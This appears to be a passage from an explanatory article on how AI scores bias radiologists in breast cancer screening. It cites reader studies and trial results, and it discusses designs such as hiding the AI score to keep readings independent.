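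Smaller experiments show that the risk is real. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. With AI, they caught 75 percent of cancers, down from 81 percent, and correctly cleared 86 percent of healthy women, up from 67 percent. Both figures moved towards the AI's own results. After seeing the AI's assessment, individual radiologists withdrew 168 of their flags and added only six. About a third of the withdrawn flags were for real cancers.

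The same study found that people also read mammograms differently when a high proportion show cancer. When radiologists first read the study's mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, they caught 61 percent of the cancers and cleared 98 percent of the healthy women. The study's readers, even without AI, flagged far more of the cancers but also far more of the healthy women. A second stage always receives a similarly concentrated mix, so a programme can't assume that its readers will perform as they do in ordinary screening.

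Wrong advice can have much larger effects. In an experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 percent, and that of inexperienced readers from 80 to 20 percent. In another study, ten readers caught 71 percent of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39 percent when they could see that the AI had not marked them. These studies show that readers can be swayed, but both were small and contained far more AI errors than real screening does, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

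Radiologists may also come to rely on the AI more as they gain experience with it. The gain in cancers found rose from 20 percent in MASAI's interim analysis to 29 percent in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists' increasing trust in the AI may be one reason. Lång and colleagues had warned that good results could eventually lead radiologists to trust it too much. In Anthropic's filter, the first score has a fixed weight of 0.55, which engineers can test and change. The weight a radiologist gives the AI's score is unknown and may differ from one radiologist to the next.

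One solution is to hide the score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the design used in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This keeps the readings independent, but radiologists lose the help that a visible score can give, and the number of first readings doesn't fall. A programme that wants to keep the score visible could mix old mammograms with known cancers and low scores into the normal workload, hide the score on half of them, and compare how many cancers its radiologists find with and without the score.
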